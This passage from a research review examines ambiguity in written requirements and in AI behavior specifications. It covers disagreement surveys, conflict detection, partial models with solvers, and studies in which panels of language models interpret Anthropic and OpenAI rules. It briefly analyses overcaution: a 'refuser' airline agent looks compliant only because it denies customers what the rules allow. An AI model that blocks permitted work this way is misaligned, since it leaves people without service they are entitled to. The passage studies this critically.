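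The threshold has a large effect on the results. In the pronoun data, 21.5% of the cases are nocuous at a threshold of 0.6, 48% at 0.8 and 62.5% at 0.9. A survey can't be used to establish which figure is right, because the threshold depends on how much disagreement a project team is willing to risk. Yang and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for safety-critical systems and a looser one for something like a cookbook.

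Disagreement in a survey can also be misleading. In one case, 14 judges split evenly over whether "they" referred to "the CCSDS parameters" or "these parameters", but both expressions meant the same parameters. Yang and colleagues use software to merge such answers before counting. A harder problem is that the judges saw only one or two sentences at a time. Seven of 13 could not decide what "it" meant in a sentence about signals in an electronic system, but they had not seen the original paragraph's heading, which contained the likely answer. The survey therefore probably overstates how often people working with the full document would disagree.

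### Predicting where readers will disagree

Few projects can survey 13 people about every pronoun, so Yang and colleagues trained software to predict the result. For each noun that a pronoun might refer to, the software uses 17 clues, such as whether both are singular and how far apart they are. It estimates whether readers would settle on that noun, might choose it, or would reject it. If no noun is a clear choice, it flags the sentence. It does not choose a meaning itself, because even a good guess would leave other readers with their own interpretations. The writer knows the intended meaning and can rewrite the sentence.

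At a threshold of 0.8, the software found 98% of the nocuous cases, and 56% of the sentences it flagged were nocuous. This is only a small gain over flagging every sentence, which would have found all the nocuous cases and been right 48% of the time, because 48% of the cases were nocuous. The reported rates imply that the software flagged about 167 of the 200 sentences and missed two nocuous ones, so an analyst could have skipped only about 33. The researchers chose this balance because they considered a missed ambiguity worse than a false alarm. With a less cautious version of the software, 58% of the flagged sentences were nocuous, but it found only 85% of the nocuous cases.

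Chantree reports accuracy 28% better than simple baselines for phrases with "and" and "or", at suitable thresholds. Word endings and general statistics on how people use words were among the most successful clues.

These studies used conventional requirements documents, so applying the method to rules for AI systems is an extrapolation. The survey would need little change. A developer could show people a clause from a behavior specification and a case, ask what the clause requires, and count how many give each answer. Language models might stand in for some of the people. The prediction software would be much less useful, because it looks for unclear pronouns and conjunctions, and the dispute over basic economy upgrades comes from two rules whose grammar is fairly clear.

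### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Some misunderstandings begin before anything is written down. Requirements often start as conversations in which a customer describes an idea and an analyst takes notes. If the analyst misunderstands the customer, the written requirement may be clear but wrong.

In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi simulated 34 interviews between an analyst and a customer. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and seven software engineers, each with ideas for new products. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview. The researchers used the notes and recordings to extract 232 fragments of speech that the analyst had found ambiguous.

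One customer wanted an automatic baby swing that could change its movement, because novelty relaxed her daughter. The analyst assumed she meant changes in speed, which made sense, so he asked nothing further. Later, while describing the controls, she mentioned choosing sequences of movements in different directions, and the analyst realized that she had meant direction all along. If the conversation had ended before then, he might have written a clear requirement for a swing with variable speed, and reviewers reading the text would have found nothing wrong.

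Such delayed discoveries made up 7% of the ambiguous fragments in interviews with the experts and 1% in interviews with software engineers. These figures do not measure how common the problem is, since they include only misunderstandings that came to light during the interview. The interviews with experts were also longer on average, and most took place after the analyst had become more alert to the problem. The researchers say that the interviews were not a rigorous empirical study.

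When the analyst did notice an ambiguity, asking about it was often useful. One customer wanted an app to show the position of the next bus as well as the time until it arrived, and the analyst could not see why. The customer wanted to know whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, so that he could decide whether to travel another way. The researchers judged that more than 90% of the ambiguous fragments led to information like this, which the customer had left unsaid or neither person had considered. An analyst who picks the most likely meaning without asking misses that information, even if the guess is right.

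### Does ambiguity do much harm?

Two studies of real software projects cast doubt on whether this effort is worthwhile. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, found that ambiguous requirements explained very little of the trouble in one project. Philippo and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, compared several projects and found no correlation between requirement ambiguity and project success.

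These results are a good argument against trying to remove every ambiguity. They fit better with Chantree's approach, which implies that many ambiguities are harmless because readers agree about them. Developers also talk to customers, know the field and show people early versions, so they can correct many misunderstandings before the project ends. Success is a coarse measure, though, because a project may deliver a working system after spending weeks rebuilding part of it, and a rare misunderstanding may do serious damage without affecting the average.

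The results may not apply to an AI agent working from written rules. The developers in these projects could ask what a requirement meant. The airline agent usually can't, and if the wording of its policy suggests the wrong reading, it may repeat the mistake with thousands of customers. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the comparison, but it doesn't show that ambiguity causes more harm in AI systems. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of deployed agents.

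### Goals that conflict only in some situations

A review can also miss a conflict between two requirements that are clear and almost always compatible, because only an unusual event makes it impossible to satisfy both. In *Managing Conflicts in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) call this *divergence* and the event that triggers it a *boundary condition*.

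Suppose an airline has two goals:

- **G₁:** If the airline cancels a flight, every passenger on it gets a seat on another of its flights within 24 hours.
- **G₂:** The airline never takes a confirmed seat on a departing flight away from a passenger.

On an ordinary day there are empty seats, so the airline can achieve both. Now suppose that a storm cancels one flight just before a holiday. Every seat on the airline's other flights over the next 24 hours already belongs to somebody, and all of those passengers turn up. Call this situation B. Let Dom stand for the relevant facts about the world, including that the airline cannot add seats at such short notice. The two goals diverge because three things are true:

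1. Dom, B, G₁ and G₂ cannot all hold. The stranded passengers need seats, and the only seats belong to people who must keep them.
2. Dropping either goal removes the inconsistency. Without G₂, the airline can give the stranded passengers other people's seats. Without G₁, it can let them wait.
3. B can really happen.

With more than two goals, the second condition requires that dropping any one of them restores consistency, so every goal on the list must contribute to the conflict. If the storm grounded the whole fleet for two days, for example, the airline could not achieve G₁ even if it abandoned G₂. That would be a feasibility problem with G₁ alone. The third condition keeps engineers from rewriting goals to handle a situation that can't arise.

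Once engineers have found B, the airline knows what it has to decide. It could weaken G₁ by promising the first free seat instead of a seat within 24 hours. It could weaken G₂ by letting the agent pay volunteers to give up their seats. Or it could leave some seats unsold before holidays to make B less likely. The stakeholders have to negotiate which of these is best.

Testing an AI agent on ordinary cases cannot reveal this kind of conflict. An agent could pass a thousand tests of each goal on days with empty seats, and the results would not show what it does in the storm. Comparing the wording of the two rules may not help either, because neither contradicts the other. Someone has to search for the situation in which the rules clash.

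### Searching for conflicts with software

If engineers write the requirements in a formal language, software can do some of this searching. Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) study requirements about timing, where conflicts are easy to overlook because the effect of one event may come several steps later. Here is their example, with seconds as the unit of time:

- **R₁:** The system responds to every request after 3 to 4 seconds.
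- **R₂:** If a repair signal arrives, the system goes silent 5 seconds later and stays silent for 3 seconds.

Suppose a repair signal arrives at second 0 and a request at second 3. R₁ requires a response between seconds 6 and 7, but R₂ requires silence from second 5 to second 8. At second 3 the system has not yet broken either requirement, but it can no longer satisfy both. A request at that moment is therefore a boundary condition, as defined above.

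The researchers use a test called *rt-consistency* (real-time consistency). A set of requirements passes if every sequence of events that has not yet violated a requirement can continue forever without violating one. R₁ and R₂ each pass alone but fail together. The test detects sets that allow a system to reach a point where it can no longer avoid violating a requirement. This is stricter than checking whether the system can ever satisfy all the requirements at once. R₁ and R₂ would pass that weaker check, since both hold if no repair signal ever arrives.

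Adding a third requirement, that no request arrives during the 5 seconds after a repair signal, makes the set consistent. Checking requirements in pairs saves time but can therefore give the wrong answer, since R₁ and R₂ conflict as a pair but the full set does not. The reverse can also happen, as with the laptop, where small groups of requirements may be compatible but the whole list may not be. The researchers' methods therefore start with a small group and look for a sequence of events that leads to a trap. If that sequence breaks another requirement in the full set, the software adds that requirement to the group and searches again. If it breaks none, the conflict also exists in the full set.

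A human should also recheck the third requirement, because it restricts what people outside the system do. Unless something enforces it, a customer can still send a request during a repair, and the requirements can then conflict even though they are consistent as written.

Jéron and colleagues tried three versions of the search on six sets of 15 to 29 requirements for a factory system in which a carriage and a mechanical arm move objects onto a conveyor belt. The first version found five inconsistencies in the smallest set and one in the next, but its running time grew from 24 seconds on the smallest set to almost an hour and a half on the largest. The second finished the largest set in 138 seconds but missed the inconsistency in the second set. The third found as many inconsistencies as the first and took under four minutes on the largest set. None found a problem in the other four sets,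 but those sets may still contain inconsistencies because the searches were limited. The researchers recommend running several methods in parallel.

Twenty-nine requirements is a small number for a real system, and a behavior specification for a general-purpose model would be much harder to formalize than the movements of a carriage. Even for a small rule text, somebody first has to translate each sentence into the formal language, which means choosing a reading. In R₁, a "request" might count from when a customer sends it or from when the system accepts it. If the system accepts nothing during a repair, R₁ conflicts with R₂ only on the first reading. An engineer who picks one reading without noticing will get a precise answer about only that version of the requirement. The engineer could instead keep both versions and run the check on each.

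## Can a design be checked while several readings remain open?

Keeping and checking every version of the requirements is practical when there are only a few. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline rules. If each gap had two readings and every combination was possible, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions of the rules to check. Software engineers have a more compact method, the partial model, which describes all the versions at once so a program can reason about them together.

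"Model" here means a diagram or formal description of a design or a set of requirements, not an AI model. In a partial model, engineers mark some parts as undecided. Settling every undecided part in a permitted way produces a complete model, called a **concretization**. The partial model stands for the set of all its concretizations.

### Four kinds of annotation

Salay, Chechik and Horkoff, in *Managing Requirements Uncertainty with Partial Models*, use the example of a planned system for scheduling meetings. Their diagram shows the people and software involved, with their goals and tasks. Much is still unsettled. Jack thinks the person who calls a meeting should pick the date, for instance, while Anne would leave it to the participants. The analyst can record such doubts with four annotations:

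- **May exist (M):** Participants may have the task of deciding which dates are convenient, or the system may not need that task at all.
- **May be several (S):** There are other ways to organize a meeting besides using the scheduler, but nobody has listed them yet. One element stands for all of them.
- **May be the same as another (V):** Somebody must determine the meeting date, but the analyst doesn't know who. The task goes to a placeholder called "Date Determiner", which can later merge with the scheduler or another participant in the process.
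- **May be incomplete (INC):** This applies to the whole diagram and means that the analyst may still add elements to it.

An element can have more than one annotation. The details that participants must provide are marked both M and S, because there may be none or several. Salay and colleagues also annotate the links that trace one uncertain diagram to another.

Each annotation has an exact logical meaning. The analyst starts with a formula that only one diagram satisfies. For every element, the formula requires that it exists, that there is only one of it, and that it is distinct from every other element. It also requires that the diagram contains nothing else. M removes the requirement that an element exists, S that there is only one of it, V that it is distinct, and INC that there is nothing else. With fewer requirements, more diagrams satisfy the formula, and all the diagrams that satisfy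 it are the concretizations.

M is the most useful annotation for competing readings. Salay and colleagues recommend it when stakeholders have given conflicting information and the alternatives are known, because the analyst can keep all the alternatives in the diagram until somebody decides between them. INC is better suited to cases where information is missing.

### All, some or none

Let Φ be the formula for a partial model and P the property an engineer wants to check. A formula is satisfiable if its variables can take values that make it true, and a program called a solver can search for such values or prove that there are none. Famelis, Salay and Chechik, in *Partial Models*, use a solver to answer two questions:

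1. **Can the property hold?** The solver tries to satisfy Φ ∧ P, meaning "Φ and P". A solution describes a concretization that has the property.
2. **Can the property fail?** The solver tries to satisfy Φ ∧ ¬P, meaning "Φ and not P". A solution describes a concretization that lacks the property. If there is no solution, every concretization has it.

The two answers together give the verdict:

| Can P hold? | Can P fail? | P holds in |
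|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | All concretizations |
| Yes | Yes | Some concretizations |
| No | Yes | No concretization |
| No | No | Nothing to check, because the partial model contradicts itself |

The last row shows why both questions are needed. If Φ contradicts itself, it has no concretizations, so there is none in which P can fail. An engineer who asked only whether P can fail would mistake a contradictory model for a consistent one in which P always holds.

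When the verdict is "some", the solver also supplies one design that has the property and one that doesn't. Famelis and colleagues describe a team designing a file-sharing program. The team has three ideas for what the program should do after a download and hasn't decided whether users may restart a finished download, so there are six possible designs. The team checks whether users can always cancel what the program is doing. The verdict is "some", and the solver produces a design in which they can't, because the program keeps serving the people already connected to it after a download and the user has no way to stop it. The team now knows which behavior to examine, although the client still hasn't said which design it wants.

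### A worked example with two open choices

In the file-sharing example, the design is undecided and the property is fixed. With competing readings, the program is often finished but nobody has settled what the rules require of it. The two questions still apply if each open reading becomes a variable in the formula.

Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket this morning, now wants a different flight, and is willing to pay for an upgrade. Two of the gaps in the airline's rules matter here:

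- *u* is true if an upgrade unlocks flight changes.
- *r* is true if a customer may cancel and rebook to get around the ban on changes.

That makes four combinations. We can consider three simple booking programs. The *refuser* turns the customer away. The *upgrader* upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight. The *changer* changes the flight without an upgrade, which the rules forbid under every reading.

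| *u* | *r* | Refuser does nothing forbidden | Upgrader does nothing forbidden | Changer does nothing forbidden | Refuser denies nothing the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| False | True | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| True | False | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| True | True | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| **Verdict** | | **All** | **Some** | **None** | **Some** |

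The upgrader does nothing forbidden exactly when *u* is true, so its P is *u*. Φ allows all four combinations, so the solver can satisfy both Φ ∧ *u* and Φ ∧ ¬*u*, and the verdict is "some". For the changer, P is false in every combination, so the solver cannot satisfy Φ ∧ P and the verdict is "none".

The refuser scores "all" only because it does nothing, and so can't do anything forbidden. The last column therefore shows a second property, that the program never denies the customer something the rules allow. For the refuser, this holds only if *u* and *r* are both false, which is one combination in four. A developer who checked only for forbidden actions would conclude that the refuser is the best of the three programs. Choosing between programs with mixed verdicts requires an acceptance criterion from outside the solver.

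### What happens when somebody decides

Engineers call the removal of alternatives **refinement**. One partial model refines another if it has at least one concretization and all its concretizations are also concretizations of the other. Famelis and Chechik (2017), in *Managing Design-Time Uncertainty*, describe two ways to do this. The airline could settle one question, for example by deciding that customers may not cancel and rebook to avoid the ban. This sets *r* to false and removes two rows of the table. Or it could impose a condition without settling either question. For example, it could decide never to allow rebooking while forbidding the upgrade route. This adds the condition "if *r*, then *u*" to Φ and removes only the second row.

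Refinement cannot change an "all" verdict, because a property that holds in every member of a set also holds in every member of any subset. A "none" verdict cannot change for the same reason, so only "some" can. For example, if the airline decides that upgrades do not unlock flight changes, the upgrader's verdict goes from "some" to "none". The engineers do not have to repeat the checks that came out as "all", whatever the airline decides about *u* and *r*.

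This protection doesn't cover new readings. Suppose the rules could also be read as requiring the agent to transfer such customers to a human. The refuser, which turns them away, would break the rules on that reading, so its result would no longer be "all". Famelis and Chechik assume that developers already know which decisions are open and have collected the alternatives. A partial model can't supply a reading that nobody thought of, so developers have to find the ambiguities first.

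Checking a design while several readings remain open can sometimes show which questions need an answer. In *Supporting Early Decision-Making in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Horkoff, Salay and colleagues returned to the meeting scheduler and asked whether people could organize meetings without the software. This option was not viable when they treated every uncertain element as definite. When they took the uncertainty into account, it became viable as long as participating in a meeting no longer required providing details. The analysts could accept the option while leaving several other questions open. The solver took about 21 seconds to find the possible results and another seven to find the condition.

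### How much time does it save?

In 2012 Famelis and colleagues tested whether using partial models is faster than checking each alternative separately. They generated random partial models with 30, 240, 930 or 2,550 elements and 5, 50, 100 or 200 concretizations, along with random properties of four logical types. They then timed the same tasks with both methods.

The partial model always produced a verdict and an example faster than handling the alternatives separately. It was about 2.5 times as fast with five alternatives and 20 to 30 times as fast with 50 or more. For refinement, engineers also need to build a new partial model that contains only the alternatives with a given property. With five alternatives, this took at least 20 times as long as handling them separately. With 200, it was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast on all but the largest models.

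Random formulas may not resemble real designs, so the researchers also tried a real bug in UMLet, a program for drawing diagrams. Pasted items could end up hidden behind others. A proposed fix broke two consistency rules, and the researchers counted 220 ways to repair it, although Famelis and Chechik's later account gives 44. The solver showed that pasting would still create a new item under every repair, but would put it on top under only some. Both checks were about 31 times as fast as checking the repairs separately, but building the filtered models was about 5 and 20 times slower.

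The sets in the random tests had at most 200 alternatives, fewer than the 256 combinations that eight yes-or-no choices can produce. A later example by Famelis and Chechik had 360 concretizations. Both numbers are far below 32,768, so it's unclear whether the speed advantage would hold for a rule text with as many gaps as the airline's.

Sometimes checking two extreme cases is enough. Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues (2017), in *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models*, examined a medical device that measures depth perception in young patients. Two states of the design left undecided the level that the device would assign to the patient. They filled in the unknown values first in the least favorable way, then in the most favorable. The property failed in the first case and held in the second, so the verdict was "maybe", their equivalent of "some". This shortcut requires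 knowing which extreme is unfavorable, which depends on the property. For the airline, the strictest reading is the hardest test of whether an agent does anything forbidden, but the most permissive reading is the hardest test of whether it denies customers something they are entitled to.

### Translating the readings into logic

None of these studies involved AI agents, so using partial models to check agents is a proposal. One obstacle is translating the readings into a formal language. Language models can now do much of this translation, and inconsistencies in their translations can help reveal ambiguity.

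Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, and used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not. In one example, where the permitted temperature range was 33 to 40°C, one translation excluded both endpoints, another included both, and a third included 40 but not 33. The solver identified the temperatures at which the translations disagreed.

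Hall and Eiers then had the language model rewrite the 12 requirements until the translations of each one agreed, and left the final review to a person. This is useful if someone is ready to choose a reading. For a partial model, it would be better to keep the different translations, because each is a candidate reading. Agreement is weak evidence that a requirement is clear, because repeated translations by one language model can all rest on the same assumption.

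In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) arrange candidate translations from strict to lenient. For example, a strict translation of the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" requires both an exchange of certificates and a signed token with permission to make payments, while a lenient one accepts any valid credentials. A system can safely enforce the most lenient translations that still guarantee what the rule means, and other systems can safely rely on the strictest translations that the rule guarantees, so the method looks for both. Some situations then clearly satisfy the rule, some clearly violate it, and a formula describes the rest, which somebody would have to ask about.

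In 20 cloud-security cases that experts reviewed, this method never chose an unsafe translation, whereas choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases. The researchers then tried another 152 statements and confirmed three unsafe choices. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged. Their proof that the method is safe assumes that the language model used to judge whether one statement follows from another in the given context never accepts an inference that doesn't hold.

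Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a check of this general kind. According to its *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the product checks a chatbot's answers against business rules written in formal logic. An answer can be valid, invalid, or "satisfiable", meaning it could be true or false depending on facts missing from the conversation. When several language models translate the conversation into logic differently, the product can report the ambiguity and show up to two interpretations, with scenarios in which they differ. AWS describes the logical step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

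### Why a solver can't check most learned policies

The other obstacle is the agent. A solver can analyze the three booking programs above because each consists of a few explicit steps. A neural network is also a mathematical function, so in principle a solver can analyze it, and researchers hold an annual competition for software that does this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on networks with up to 138 million parameters, though many were far smaller. A test on classifying sentences used a network with about 4,000 parameters and an input of 30 numbers. Another used two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 70,000 parameters each. Its organizers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

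The properties in the competition are also narrow. For the two transformers, the question was whether tiny changes to an image's pixels could change its classification. Ladner and colleagues say that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The language models that companies use as agents have billions of parameters or more.

Even a much faster solver would need a precise statement of what to check. Famelis and colleagues handle "for every" by writing out every case. In a diagram with four arrows, a rule about pairs of arrows becomes a formula with ten terms. A rule for the airline agent has to hold in every conversation a customer might start. Nobody can write out all those conversations, or define in numbers which of them contain a request to change a flight.

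Developers can avoid part of this problem by checking what the policy produces instead of the policy itself. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model writes a plan as a program before the agent acts. Verification software then rejects the plan unless every possible way of carrying it out complies with the rules. Developers could plausibly add the open readings to such a check as variables, so that the agent carries out only plans that comply under every reading. The guarantee would apply to one plan at a time, since the same policy might write a bad plan for the next customer.

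Some rules are difficult to check even in this way. *PROBE* (2026) tests agents in a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules. Ordinary code can check 16 of them, but the other four need a judgment about language, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change. *PolicyGuard* (2026) generated checklists from airline rules and found that most of the requirements concerned procedure, which software can't check from the agent's booking commands alone. The dispute over upgrades is one of the easier cases, because it concerns the order of two commands.

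### Estimating the verdicts from tests

Developers usually have to rely on tests to check the policy as a whole. A finished run is a fixed record, so if the readings are precise enough, a tester can say exactly which of them it satisfies. Testers still can't be sure which readings the policy would satisfy in runs that nobody has tried.

Suppose the property is that the agent never does anything forbidden. A single action that a reading forbids shows that the policy fails that reading, so testers can establish a verdict of "none" by finding a violation for each reading. They can't establish "all", because the next run might contain a violation even if the first thousand did not. They can't fully establish "some" either, because that would require proof that the policy satisfies at least one reading on every run.

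In practice, testers can estimate how often violations occur. For each reading rᵢ, let vᵢ(π) be the probability that a run of policy π violates it, given a stated mix of tasks. "All" then means that every vᵢ appears to be below an agreed limit. This claim is weaker than the solver's, and confidence in it should depend on the number of runs and on whether the test tasks resemble real use.

Refinement also becomes less reliable. If the airline rules out a reading, testers can ignore the results for it and keep the rest, as long as the agent stays the same. But the airline will probably want to add its decision to the rule text, and the new wording may change what the agent does, as it did when Anthropic clarified the airline rules for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier results come from an agent following the old text, so even a policy that passed on every reading would need testing again.

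## How can disagreement over an AI behavior specification be measured?

A tester needs a list of a rule's possible readings to estimate how often an agent violates each one, but behavior specifications don't include such a list. Researchers have looked for competing readings in the verdicts of judges interpreting the same rule, in the answers of models given the same dilemma, and in the wording of the specification. These methods resemble the surveys that requirements engineers use to find nocuous ambiguity, but language models replace most of the human readers, which makes it practical to cover thousands of conversations.

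### Borrowing interpretive strategies from law

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) starts from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and compares answers using written principles. Developers then use the results to train another model. If a principle has several readings, the training depends on which one the judging model happens to use. Under a rule to minimize harm, for instance, the judging model might count only physical injury in one case and also count damage to reputation in the next.

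Courts face the same difficulty, and lawyers have names for many of the methods judges use to deal with it. He et al. turned twelve of these methods into instructions for a language model. Their *Narrow* strategy is modeled on textualism, which keeps to the words of a law, and *Broad* is modeled on purposivism, which looks to the law's purpose. The other ten come from more specific maxims, such as interpreting a text as a whole.

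An interpretation counts as reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- **Relevance:** it relies on the text of the rules.
- **Groundedness:** there is a legal or practical reason for applying the rules in this way.
- **Consistency:** the reasoning is coherent and free of contradictions.

These conditions exclude a judge who ignores the wording, but they still allow many readings. Both readings of the airline's rules would probably qualify, since *Broad* may favor permanent status and *Narrow* may favor the current cabin. He and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of twelve strategies was subjective and that ethical or cultural traditions could supply other readings.

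### Turning a split verdict into a number

Suppose several interpreters judge whether a reply complies with a rule, and let *p* be the share who say "yes". He and colleagues measure their disagreement by its entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the interpreters split evenly. For five judges who split three to two, *p* is 0.6, so

*H* = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971.

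A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.722, so a single dissenter produces most of the possible disagreement. Averages over many conversations are hard to interpret, because an average of 0.36 could mean that one judge dissents in half of the conversations or that the panel splits three to two in 37% of them. Entropy is also the same whether three judges pass the reply and two fail it or the other way around, so it doesn't show which verdict the majority gave.

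### What five judges made of 56 rules

He et al. had five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. The replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The researchers set aside 5,000 conversations for testing. To save money, they screened all 56 rules on only 1,000 of these, then ran the five rules with the highest entropy on the full 5,000.

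On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules the figure was above 85%. One requires a reply to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Some of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Anthropic had written its principles for comparing two replies, as in "choose the response that most supports freedom", and the researchers rephrased them as duties that every reply must fulfill. A reader can easily say that two pasta recipes support freedom equally, but it is much less clear whether a pasta recipe fulfills a duty to support freedom.

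This might also explain an odd result for the equality rule, which divided the five models in most conversations. When one of those models, Qwen2.5-32B, applied the different legal strategies to the rule, its verdicts hardly changed. The highest average entropy was 0.029, the lowest for any of the 56 rules, compared with 0.536 for a rule on minimizing existential risks. So a panel of different models and a panel of different strategies can give opposite impressions of the same rule. Perhaps each model has its own answer to whether an unrelated reply can comply, and keeps it under every legal strategy.

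### Constraining the interpreter or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tested two remedies. One leaves the rule's wording unchanged and tells all five judges to use the same strategy. For each of the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest without this instruction, but the benefit varied by rule. Most strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies removed more disagreement where the judges had been divided than it created where they had agreed.

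Without the instruction, all five models leaned toward the *Broad* strategy on average, although the strength of the tendency varied by model and most of them read a few rules more narrowly. A developer who doesn't specify how to interpret the rules is therefore relying on the judge's default interpretation, which may change if they switch to another judge.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed revisions, and Qwen2.5-32B judged conversations under each revision using all twelve strategies. In one version of the method, the small model produced ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the small model with a reward for agreement among the twelve interpreters and a smaller reward for staying close to the original wording. These are the best revisions of the five rules, with the average entropy over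 the 5,000 conversations:

| Subject of the rule | Original: a reply must... | Revised: a reply must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect the right" to them | "not contain any content that violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
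| Threats to humanity | "minimize overall threats" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For scale, one dissenter among twelve interpreters in every conversation would give an average of 0.414. After the revisions, the interpreters almost always agreed.

But it is easy to get agreement by changing what a rule requires. The method without training changed the rule on long-term risks to require an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Seven people compared the revisions with the original rules. This method's revisions failed their check, but the revisions in the table passed, and most of the seven found no substantial shift in meaning.

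The first three revisions each replace a positive duty with a prohibition. For example, a strict reader could fail a pasta recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to discourage torture, but it would pass under the revised rule because it doesn't condone torture. The revision removes the ambiguity by adopting the more lenient reading. That may well be what Anthropic wanted, but the entropy figures can't confirm it, since a rule so strict that every interpreter failed every reply would also produce low entropy. He and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

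### Making twelve models choose between values

A specification can also leave a model without clear guidance when two good aims conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated many such situations and compared what models did.

Researchers began with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that made it hard to serve both values, plus versions in which the user clearly favored one of them. In one example, a user about to face a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, or about 300,000 after near-duplicates were removed.

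Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible ways of answering, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then matched every reply to one of them. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores, which is how widely the scores spread around their average. Each scenario involves two values and so has two standard deviations, and they used the larger as the disagreement score.

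The cutoff for high disagreement was 1.5. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the average is 3.5 and every model is 1.5 points away from it, so the scenario just qualifies. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models, and in more than 220,000 at least one pair of models differed significantly.

None of this is yet evidence about a specification, because the values came from conversations and the twelve models come from developers with different rules. To make the connection, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full document and decided whether a reply complied. If at least two of the three called it non-compliant or ambiguous, it failed. The researchers sampled 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups:

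| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When scenarios are instead sorted by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7% of low-disagreement scenarios and 9.7% of high-disagreement ones, more than 13 times as often.

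Zhang and colleagues argue that these unanimous failures point to defects in the document. If five models try different approaches and none is acceptable, perhaps no acceptable approach exists. In one case, a user asks for information that could be risky but has legitimate research uses. Answering breaks the safety principles, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

The table supports this argument less strongly than the increase suggests, because failures of every kind become more common as disagreement rises. Among scenarios in which at least one OpenAI model fails, all five fail in 4.6% of the random group and 6.2% of the group with high disagreement among them. Most of the increase could be due to harder scenarios. The argument still has some support, because the share of unanimous failures didn't fall, even though more varied replies should make it more likely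 that at least one is acceptable. In about 95% of the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, at least one of them complied, so disagreement is better used to decide which cases a person should read than to count defects.

### How well do the judges agree?

The results also depend on the three judging models, which often disagreed about whether a reply complied. Across 5,000 replies, pairs of judges agreed 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the time, or 72.3% on average. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, since even judges who guess agree some of the time.

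Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. The three judges flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of replies, an average of about 40%. If each had flagged 40% at random, two of them would both flag a reply 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both pass it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree in 52% of cases. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

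A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call 0.42 "moderate". This disagreement greatly affects the main finding. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models fail 9.7% of the time by the judges' majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's flag is enough.

Zhang and colleagues read cases where the judges disagreed and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversight. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed plan that left both out. One judge, o3, found this compliant because nothing in the plan was false. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, considered the omission itself a breach of factual accuracy. A sentence in the specification could settle whether the duty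 to be factual covers what a reply leaves out.

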